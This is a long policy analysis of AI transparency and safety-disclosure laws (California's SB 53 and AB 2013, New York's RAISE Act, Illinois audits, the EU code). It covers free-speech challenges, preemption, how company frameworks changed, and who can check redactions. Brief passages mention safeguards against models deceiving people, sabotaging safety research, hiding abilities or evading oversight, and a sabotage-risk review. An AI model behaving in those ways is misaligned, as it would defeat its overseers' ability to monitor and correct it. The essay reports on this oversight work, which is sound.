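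Timing also helps the state with SB 53, which requires transparency reports only on models that companies release or substantially modify after it took effect. That puts those companies in roughly Monsanto's position after 1978. AB 2013, by contrast, covers models released since January 2022, including some released before the law existed.

### When a state may compel a company to speak

A redaction clause does less to answer the free-speech objection, because a company can still object to having to write the rest of the document. When a government in the US orders a company to publish information about its products, it regulates the company's speech. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that a judge might apply, and the choice of test often decides the case.

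| Test | Speech it applies to | What the state must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zauderer | Purely factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |
| Central Hudson (intermediate scrutiny) | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that is not commercial | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

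The lenient test, which most disclosure laws pass, comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require him to disclose this, because a business has little constitutional interest in leaving accurate information about its services out of its advertising.

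In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that large social media companies report how their policies defined and handled hate speech, racism, misinformation and similar categories. X Corp., then a separate company owned by Musk, argued that the requirement made it take positions on disputed political questions. The judges agreed that the reports were not commercial speech, so they applied strict scrutiny instead of the more lenient test for commercial disclosures. But they suggested that a state could still make a company disclose its terms of service and its existing moderation policies.

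Another Ninth Circuit decision may be a bigger threat to AI laws. The court blocked a California law that required online services to report the risks their products posed to children and how they would reduce them. The judges objected that the law made businesses "opine on" those risks. SB 53 also requires companies to assess risks and explain how they address them, although those risks involve weapons and cyberattacks rather than what children might read.

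### What xAI's lawsuit means for SB 53

xAI came closer to winning on speech than on property. Bernal started from the position that a duty to publish directly to the public faces strict scrutiny unless it concerns commercial speech. In extracts reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he found that AB 2013 probably does concern commercial speech, because it gives customers information they can use to compare models. He was inclined to think the required facts were uncontroversial, but he still declined to apply Zauderer, since the Supreme Court has rarely used it outside misleading advertising. Under Central Hudson, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, which was not enough to suspend the law. (He also rejected a claim that the law was too vague, partly because xAI seemed to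 use the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without trouble.)

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. It argued that the state's only stated interest amounted to "consumer curiosity", according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California replied that transparency for the public is an important interest in itself. A coalition of scholars and campaign groups supported the state, and a summary of their brief by S.T.O.P. (2026), a privacy group, makes what seems to me the best practical point, that xAI has not identified any concrete burden and remains free to add its own context to what it publishes. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates for free speech, also took California's side. It wants governments to have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

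Some of the state's supporters fear that a broad ruling for xAI would reach well beyond training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as at risk, though the campaigners it interviewed thought xAI would probably lose. If Bernal's approach prevailed instead, the result for SB 53 would be mixed.

The link to customers is weaker under SB 53. Someone choosing a model might want to know what medical data its developer used, but few will compare developers' procedures for supervising their own internal use. A court could conclude that this part of a framework is not commercial speech. SB 53 also requires developers to publish judgements as well as facts. It is a fact that novices using Heron completed 37% of a test, but Tarn's explanation of why it considers that risk acceptable is an opinion on a question that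 experts dispute. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts have struck down cancer warnings for glyphosate and acrylamide because scientists disagreed about the danger.

The same problem arises in a case over California's SB 261, which requires large companies to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks. The Ninth Circuit halted the law pending appeal in 2025, as the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261 Implementation Halted* (2025) explained. At a hearing in January 2026, the judges tried to work out where factual data ends and judgement-driven narrative begins, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument*. A safety framework contains both factual data and judgement-driven narrative.

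SB 53, however, lets each company describe its own policies in its own words, which is close to what the judges in *X Corp.* suggested a state could require. It does not make Tarn declare Heron dangerous or adopt an official view of how likely a catastrophe is. California can also claim a stronger interest for SB 53 than for AB 2013. Preventing an attack that kills more than 50 people is plainly a compelling aim, so even under strict scrutiny the dispute would be over whether the law was narrow enough. I expect the duty to publish test results to be easier to defend than the duty to explain how a company governs itself.

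A win for companies could also leave the public with less information. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit applied intermediate scrutiny to reports that drug makers sent to the state. Legislators who feared strict scrutiny of public documents could respond by requiring companies to make more of their disclosures confidentially to officials.

### Whether publication helps attackers

People who worry about security sometimes argue that published thresholds and safeguards give attackers useful information. A thief could compare Tarn's and Vell's frameworks to learn which company protects its model weights less well. A hostile government could learn from a system card that Heron is unusually good at biology and therefore worth stealing.

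In the academic paper *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe compared publishing AI research with disclosing software flaws. Disclosing a software flaw often helps defenders, because the maker can write a patch and send it to everyone. They warned against assuming the same for AI, because its misuse may exploit weaknesses in people or institutions that nobody can fix quickly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more political argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), urging American AI companies to lock down their research secrets to keep them from China. He cited Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom prosecutors accused of copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and systems.

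Neither work is about disclosure laws, and both came out before SB 53. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about research papers. Ding's case concerned an insider copying files, which is a reason for better security but not obviously for shorter system cards. Neither work cites an attack that used a published safety framework, and I know of no documented case, so the argument rests on analogy for now.

The argument that publication helps attackers may still be right, since attackers are unlikely to reveal which documents they found useful. California's legislators accepted a version of it when they exempted incident reports from public-records law. But it supports withholding particular details, which SB 53's redaction clause already permits. To justify abolishing the duty to publish, opponents would have to show that what remains after redaction is still dangerous. Leading companies published much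 of this material voluntarily before any law required it, and attackers can already learn a good deal about a released model by using it. Opponents also tend to leave out the benefit to defenders, since other developers can read the frameworks and copy better precautions.

### One federal rule in place of state laws

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. Its supporters argue that fifty legislatures should not each write rules for the same model when it reaches customers in every state, and that the federal government knows far more than any state about weapons and foreign spies.

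President Trump adopted the first of these arguments in an executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify onerous state laws, including any that might compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 took effect as planned three weeks later.

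Opponents of SB 53 and the RAISE Act seem to have been slow to sue. In mid-2026, lawyers supporting California against xAI wrote in Tech Policy Press that xAI's case was the first challenge to transparency laws as applied to the AI industry, which implies that nobody had yet challenged either act on those grounds. They also warned that an xAI victory would show companies how to do so.

Congress could settle the matter, and its members have produced plenty of proposals. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers. The ones that matter most here would replace state rules, not merely cancel them:

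- A draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.
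- A Senate draft, described by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block the release of unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws.

Neither had become law by early December 2026. Another House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for training data. A federal disclosure law would also face the free-speech objection, since the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states.

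The complaint about a patchwork is weak for these particular laws because New York copied most of California's text. It could become stronger if New York's new office writes its own rules or California adopts its November proposals. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the states as laboratories trying out different approaches, but it also found that states and countries disagree on key definitions and scope.

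The effect of preemption on secrecy depends on what replaces the state laws. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would keep some disclosure, so a company might publish much the same documents under federal law. But its three-year freeze would probably stop California from adopting the stricter measures it proposed in November, and a safety group quoted by Roll Call thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A bill that suspended state laws without replacing them would return companies to voluntary publication.

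### Refusals and delays in Europe

In Europe, companies could object without going to court because signing the EU code was voluntary. Meta rejected all of it in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". xAI refused the chapters on transparency and copyright. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and said requirements outside the safety provisions harmed innovation. Google signed the whole code but warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could chill AI development in Europe.

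Meta had a point, since the code specifies documents that the Act never mentions, such as the Model Report. But a company that refuses to sign the code must still meet the Act's duties. xAI agreed to the safety and security chapter, which gives the AI Office the most sensitive information about risk, but it soon sued in California over a summary that the public could read.

European officials also have to consider whether a company that dislikes the rules will withhold its best models from Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU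 and 15% in the UK.

The study recorded 68 delays and non-releases and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the main cause, particularly the rules on training models with personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. But they had to infer the causes from public sources, and a company whose product wasn't ready may prefer to blame a regulator.

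The finding is encouraging for supporters of disclosure, but it is early. The Act's duties for general-purpose models were in effect for only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should still take the risk of regulatory delays seriously.

Companies were delaying fewer models over time. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no publicly released model that a company had delayed or withheld from either market. Companies released several specialised models only to selected users, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable, which had been widely available, and the restricted version of Mythos. The researchers concluded that American national security concerns might now limit Europe's access to frontier AI more than European regulation does.

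## Whether companies publish more than they did before

The largest AI companies added many safety commitments to their published frameworks in 2026 but also loosened many older ones, and few of the changes clearly came from a law. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published a framework, or at least a draft, before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, so the law isn't the reason they started.

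### The Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI developers disclose about themselves and their models. The California Report took its figures on openness from the 2024 edition. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100, with one point for each item they disclosed, such as the size of their training data or the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six.

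Companies' average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. That probably overstates the decline, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new, the researchers made several old ones stricter, and they scored some companies for the first time. Still, some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

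Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, how people use their models, and the models' effects on the economy. They were more open about tests for dangerous capabilities, but often left out details an outsider would need to repeat the tests. SB 53 doesn't require companies to disclose anything about most of these subjects, so a company could obey it fully and still score badly. Only a minority of the indicators cover subjects that the law also covers, such as risk thresholds and protection against theft of model weights.

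Companies that had signed the EU code scored 11.2 points higher on average than those that had not. The code probably explains little of this gap, because Wan and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model as of May 2025, and the European Commission didn't publish the code until July. Most of the gap came from information about how companies distribute their models and govern their use, such as usage policies. Wan and colleagues concluded that a company's score mainly reflected how much it cared about transparency, not pressures on the industry as a whole.

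Companies that sign the code may also have been different from the rest before they signed. A company that already discloses a lot gives up less by signing. A company's customers matter too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses about five times as many points as the others for openness about data, compute and other inputs. Amazon and IBM are in that group and signed the code. With so few companies, one or two can change an average a lot. IBM scored 95, while xAI, which signed only the code's safety chapter, scored 14.

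No 2026 edition seems to have appeared yet, so the index can't show what happened after SB 53 took effect. The frameworks themselves can.

### How the frameworks changed

For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions at seven companies. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it or how firmly it bound the company.

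Three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The share drops to just under half if new commitments are also counted.

Six of the revisions came before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and six came after. By Zhu's counts, companies added 52 commitments in the earlier six and 121 in the later six, while the number they weakened, removed or moved stayed about the same, at 113 and then 117. The comparison is rough because a different mix of companies revised their frameworks in each period, and Meta alone made 57 of the 121 later additions. Language models also did much of the coding, and no human coded the changes independently of Zhu.

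| Company | First framework | Revision in 2026 | Commitments added | Strengthened | Weakened, removed or moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | February | 26 | 4 | 56 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | May (a new, separate document) | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | April | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Meta | February 2025 | April | 57 | 13 | 11 |
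| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | June | 10 | 10 | 24 |

Anthropic made the most prominent retreat. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had implied that it would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable, but the February version dropped this. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, gives the company's two reasons. The first was that less careful rivals could take the lead if Anthropic paused alone. The second was that Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger a pause.

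Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy looks like the vaguer promises that critics of SB 53 feared, but the law probably didn't cause the change. Anthropic keeps the policy separate from the Frontier Compliance Framework it wrote for SB 53. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he must have started well before July 2025, when Senator Scott Wiener added disclosure duties to the bill.

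The same revision made Anthropic more open in another way. It now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally if they could pose significantly greater risks than its public ones. Williams and Freund thought these reports looked broadly similar in content to the quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires. California keeps those summaries confidential, so Anthropic has volunteered to publish much of what the law would let it share only with officials.

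The law's influence is easier to see in the rules Anthropic kept. The February policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks and no longer mentions cyber operations. The compliance framework it announced in December 2025 covers all three, as SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk more or less requires. Without the law, Anthropic might have had no published rules on these risks.

**OpenAI** published a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. It is both OpenAI's framework under the California law and its public summary under the EU code, although Measure 10.2 would have let OpenAI argue that no summary was necessary. In announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the older Preparedness Framework remains "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

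OpenAI's new framework leaves the company a lot of discretion. It applies to released models, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might evade oversight. It also makes few firm commitments about outside experts, whom OpenAI "may" consult.

**Google DeepMind** made its most noticeable loosening in September 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53, when it revised the threshold for models that speed up AI research. The old version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The new one refers only to "historical rates", although the company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". The company's April 2026 revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

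**Meta** was more candid about a bigger change. Its old framework prohibited releasing a model that reached the "high" risk threshold. The new one allows release once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate or lower, and its changelog records the switch from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

**xAI** replaced a numerical limit with a general standard. Its December 2025 framework required a model's dishonesty rate to be below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie. In the June 2026 version, xAI instead promises to apply acceptance criteria to each risk with a margin of security, which sounds much like the EU code. Zhu found no explanation from xAI for this or any earlier revision. xAI seems to have broken SB 53's 30-day rule, unless it posted a justification that Zhu missed or its 44 changes didn't amount to a material modification of the whole framework.

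Microsoft is a small but direct example of a company promising less because of a law. It used to promise to discuss how to improve its framework every six months. In 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying the change was "to align with regulatory obligations". A yearly review is the minimum that SB 53 and the EU code both require.

### Changes that companies don't point out

Before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that companies could no longer abandon their commitments quietly. Zhu tested a similar claim by checking each material change against the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post. In the eight revisions that came with an account, 64% of the material changes could not be fully identified from it. The account mentioned the kind of commitment involved for roughly half of those changes, but gave no usable hint of the rest, which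 made up 30% of all the changes.

Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the commitments they weakened, compared with 52% of those they strengthened. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, it explained at length why it was dropping the pause, but did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Zhu does not conclude that such omissions were deliberate, since changelog writers may simply be more eager to describe what they have added.

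Among revisions that came with an account of the changes, companies failed to clearly identify 60% of changes in the three before 1 January 2026 and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show that SB 53 made things worse, but there is no sign that it helped. The law requires a company to justify a modification, not to list every change, so a company could cover dozens of weaker promises with one paragraph about becoming more flexible.

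Readers can compare the two versions only if both are available. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog that describes four versions, but when Zhu looked, the company had removed the first three from the site that hosts the framework, so readers couldn't check the changelog against them. SB 53 requires a company to publish the new version but doesn't clearly require it to keep the old one online. Zhu proposes that companies be required to list each material change and its direction. Anthropic already does part of this by publishing marked-up copies of most of its minor revisions, but it didn't publish one for the February rewrite.

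### Redactions in practice

The redaction clause may matter less than the people arguing over it think, because a company can write a framework that contains nothing sensitive. OpenAI's framework has no marked redactions. In it, OpenAI says it tests models against "pre-determined" levels of performance but doesn't give the levels. It also lists encryption, access controls and rate limits on the use of unreleased models without saying how strict any of them are. Because OpenAI left these details out, it has no redactions to justify. Tarn could also have left out its alarm setting.

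OpenAI does explain one of the gaps. It has done less work on nuclear risks than on biological ones, partly because "nuclear weapons development cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context", a limit that comes from government secrecy rather than the company's own.

Anthropic plans to redact its Risk Reports to protect sensitive details about, for example, "our training methods and organizations with whom ..." (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). A partner's name, unlike a training method, often isn't a trade secret, so Anthropic might have to leave it in a document that SB 53 requires. But Risk Reports are voluntary, so SB 53's limits on redaction would apply only if Anthropic used one to meet its legal duties.

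When Anthropic significantly redacts a report on a "highly capable" model, its own rules require an independent reviewer to assess whether the redactions materially change the report's conclusions. Williams and Freund point out that "highly capable" is a very high bar, since the model would have to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. According to Anthropic, a later revision lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee the company, request an outside review. Anthropic still decides what to remove from most reports.

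### The first alleged breach

In February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The framework required special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without them.

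OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests and experts had found no such ability. But it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

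The dispute supports both sides of the argument about SB 53. Outsiders could accuse OpenAI of a breach because it had published a fairly specific rule and a system card to compare with it, and the accusation carried some legal weight. But OpenAI clarified the rule in the system card for the model in question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) had already warned that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation.

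OpenAI's later framework would make a similar accusation harder. It describes three tiers of cyber risk but doesn't tie specific safeguards to any of them, and OpenAI promises only "appropriate" measures. If the attorney general treated only this document as binding, the rule that the Midas Project relied on would no longer be enforceable as part of OpenAI's framework. He could argue that the Preparedness Framework still counts, because OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices. But OpenAI is still the clearest case so far of a company meeting SB 53 with a looser document than the one it already had.

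There is less evidence on compliance with the EU's duties. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined documentation on Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model or a dataset. It found 1,394 pages that mentioned the AI Act, but 1,128 of them mainly stated who was responsible for compliance, not how anyone had complied. Publishers can comply without naming the Act, and most of what they share there is much less advanced than frontier AI. The study is therefore better evidence of how small publishers behave than of whether OpenAI or Google meets its obligations.

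### Separating the laws from other causes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February, when SB 53 had been in force for about a month, which was too early to judge its effect. More evidence is available now, but a before-and-after comparison still can't separate the law's effect from the effects of everything else that changed, including competition between companies, customer demand, and the EU code's requirements.

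The attack on Hugging Face can be ruled out as a cause of the 2026 revisions in the table, which all came out by 30 June, before the attack became public on 16 July. It could well explain what companies have done since. Fortune (2026) reported one expert's view that OpenAI's call for a stronger SB 53 might help it show regulators and investors that it was on the side of safety. A company with that motive might also publish more, whatever the law required.

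A better test would compare companies that the law covers with similar ones that it doesn't. Suppose researchers checked for 20 kinds of risk information in 2025 and again in 2026, and found that large frontier developers went from disclosing 8 to 13, while developers below the $500 million revenue threshold went from 6 to 9. If public pressure and customer demand affected both groups equally, they would explain three of the large developers' five additional disclosures, and the law would account for about two.

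That assumption is weak because journalists and customers watch large companies more closely. Researchers could partly address this by also comparing different kinds of information from the same company. For example, SB 53 requires a summary of risk assessments but not the energy used in a training run. If a company became more open about both, the more likely cause would be a general concern for its reputation, whereas greater openness about risk alone would be stronger evidence that the law had an effect.

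New York's law will require more detailed frameworks from 1 January 2027, which will provide another test of whether such laws lead companies to publish more. If OpenAI then published its performance levels, or xAI put a number back in its framework, the new requirement would be a plausible reason, especially if companies not covered by the law made no similar change. To make the comparison, researchers would need to save copies of the current frameworks before that date.

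## Who can check what has been withheld

A redaction hides a passage from the public, but other people may still see it. Suppose Tarn removes Heron's score of 37% on the pathogen-growing test from its published framework and gives public safety as the reason. Readers of the framework cannot judge whether that reason justifies the redaction. An official, an auditor, an outside evaluator or a Tarn employee might be able to check it, provided they can see the score, understand it and tell someone with the power to act.

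### Regulators

The AI Office would have the score without asking for it, because Tarn signed the EU code and must send the Office its full framework and Model Report. The European Commission put the Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, including technologists, lawyers and economists. Many work on research, robotics or helping businesses adopt AI, and only one unit specialises in the safety of the most advanced models. To add expertise, the Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million that year for technical work on risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the Office to a model it considers dangerous.

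The people who can check what has been withheld have a lot to read. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 was about 120 pages long, and a Model Report has to contain more than a system card does.

The AI Office's main job is to judge whether Heron's risks are acceptable, not whether the public ought to know about them. Officials who thought Tarn had no good reason to hide the 37% figure could tell Tarn so, but their duty of confidentiality would normally stop them from publishing it themselves.

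Cal OES would have the score only if Tarn happened to include it in a summary of risks from internal use. The agency usually deals with wildfires, earthquakes and floods. It takes SB 53 reports through a portal on the page of its Cybersecurity Integration Center, so the staff who handle them may know more about hacking than about pathogens. Cal OES has hired at least one specialist, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. The agency does not seem to have published how many people it has assigned to SB 53.

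New York's office is tiny, but it has better prospects. Developers' fees let it grow without competing for general state funds. Illinois copied this funding model in its own frontier-AI law, but California's SB 53 charges developers no fees. New York's office could also probably use its rule-making power to obtain the unredacted frameworks.

### Auditors

An auditor could read the full text every year without first suspecting a problem. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to assess whether they had substantially complied with their own safety protocols, according to the bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The auditor would have had 30 days to send the attorney general a high-level summary.

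The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of this requirement first among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The requirement would have given the public little directly, because the draft exempted even the auditor's summary from public-records law. But it would have given the attorney general a regular source of leads, which SB 53 now lacks.

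Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company becomes a large frontier developer if that is later. The act otherwise copies much of SB 53, including its redaction clause.

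The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the company published under the act. The company may impose strict conditions, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the company's premises or forbidding notes. The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and explain how the audit was done.

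The audit covers compliance with the whole of section 10 of the act, and the redaction clause is in section 10. An auditor therefore has to consider whether Tarn's redactions were necessary, although the act never lists this as a separate task. If Tarn hid the 37% only to avoid embarrassment, the auditor could report the redaction as a deviation. (Incident reporting is in section 15, so the audit would examine it only as far as Tarn's framework makes promises about it.)

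Tarn would then have 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a copy of the report, and it could redact that copy under the same clause. It might remove the 37% again, but it would struggle to justify removing the auditor's conclusion that the original redaction was unnecessary. Readers would then know that the auditor had seen the number and disagreed with Tarn about hiding it.

Even if Illinois officials asked for the audit report, the act would entitle them only to the same copy, with the redactions it permits. But the act also exempts from public-records law any unredacted audit report that officials hold, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through an investigation.

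Tarn would choose and pay its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The audit also has the main weakness of SB 53, which is that a company can easily comply with its own framework if the framework is vague.

Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if the federal law also requires independent audits. Until such a law passes, the audits Illinois requires could also help other states. If Tarn uses the same framework in every state, California's attorney general could use the published audit findings as a reason to open an investigation.

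California has so far regulated AI auditors without creating much work for them. One of two bills Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 2029, bars unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law, and sets rules on auditors' independence, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor must give its report to the company it audited, but the summary mentions no duty to send the report to the state or publish it.

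Under the other new law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will develop criteria by 2028 for designating especially expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". These organizations must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their own methods, funding and governance, but not on what they found at any company. They may redact those reports on the same grounds as a developer. The law expressly does not require any developer to hire one.

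An earlier draft gave companies a stronger reason to volunteer. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if someone claimed in court that a certified model had caused injury or damage, the court would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not settle it.

WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) groups California with Connecticut and Virginia, which also have state-recognised systems for auditing AI. Running one is expensive. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported the agency's estimate that an early version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The money could still be well spent if California adopts its November proposal for mandatory independent testing, because the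 state would already have a way to recognise competent testers.

The companies have also promised audits to the White House. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, signed a two-page accord. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

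In December the six companies agreed to hire their external auditors by the 31st. They also aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027. But Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The reported terms also don't require a company to give the results to the government or the public.

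| Audit | Is it compulsory? | Who gets the full report | What officials get | What the public gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 draft (dropped in 2025) | Yes, from 2030 | The company | A high-level summary, for the attorney general | Nothing |
| Illinois act | Yes, from 2028 | The company | A redacted copy | A summary and a redacted copy |
| California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | No | The company | Nothing about the company's results | Nothing about the company's results |
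| White House accord | No, but six companies have promised one | A committee of the company's board | Nothing, unless the company chooses | Nothing, unless the company chooses |

A board committee, unlike an outside reader, can order managers to restore a passage. Directors may prefer not to, since they answer to the company and its shareholders. But Tarn could hardly defend a misleading statement as reasonable and made in good faith if its auditor had already told the board it was wrong. The attorney general could try to subpoena the audit report, although Tarn might argue that it was legally privileged.

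### Outside evaluators

Anthropic voluntarily provided the clearest case so far of an outsider judging a company's redactions. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on sabotage risk, the risk that its models would act against people's interests in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic redacted parts of the public version but gave the full text to METR, the nonprofit that later investigated the Hugging Face attack.

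In its own published review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it disputed some of the reasoning. It appears to have accepted the redactions as reasonable.

This arrangement gives readers a reason to trust the redacted report without revealing any secrets, because the reviewer has seen the missing passages and has a reputation to protect. METR also does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, whereas an auditor under the Illinois act may.

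METR still depended on Anthropic's invitation. A reviewer who publicly accused a company of hiding too much might not be invited again, and a company with something to hide does not have to invite anyone. OpenAI agreed to METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack only on the condition that METR not pursue some questions. A reviewer who sees only the full report also cannot tell whether the company's records support it.

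Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires such a review. The EU code generally requires companies to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, but testing Heron doesn't involve comparing Tarn's public summary with its full report. Anthropic's current policy requires a reviewer to assess significant redactions only for models above a very high threshold. A legislature could extend that rule to every redacted safety document without requiring companies to publish more.

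### Employees

Tarn's employees may already have seen the unredacted text, so they don't need to be invited to check it. SB 53 protects some of them, whom it calls "covered employees". A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for making a protected report, or use a contract to prevent one. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

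A covered employee can report a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern. An employee who wins a lawsuit over retaliation can recover legal fees.

A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) faulted late amendments for narrowing who qualified and weakening safeguards that critics had wanted. The earlier draft summarised by CalMatters protected employees in general, and the legislature also removed protections for contractors before passing the bill.

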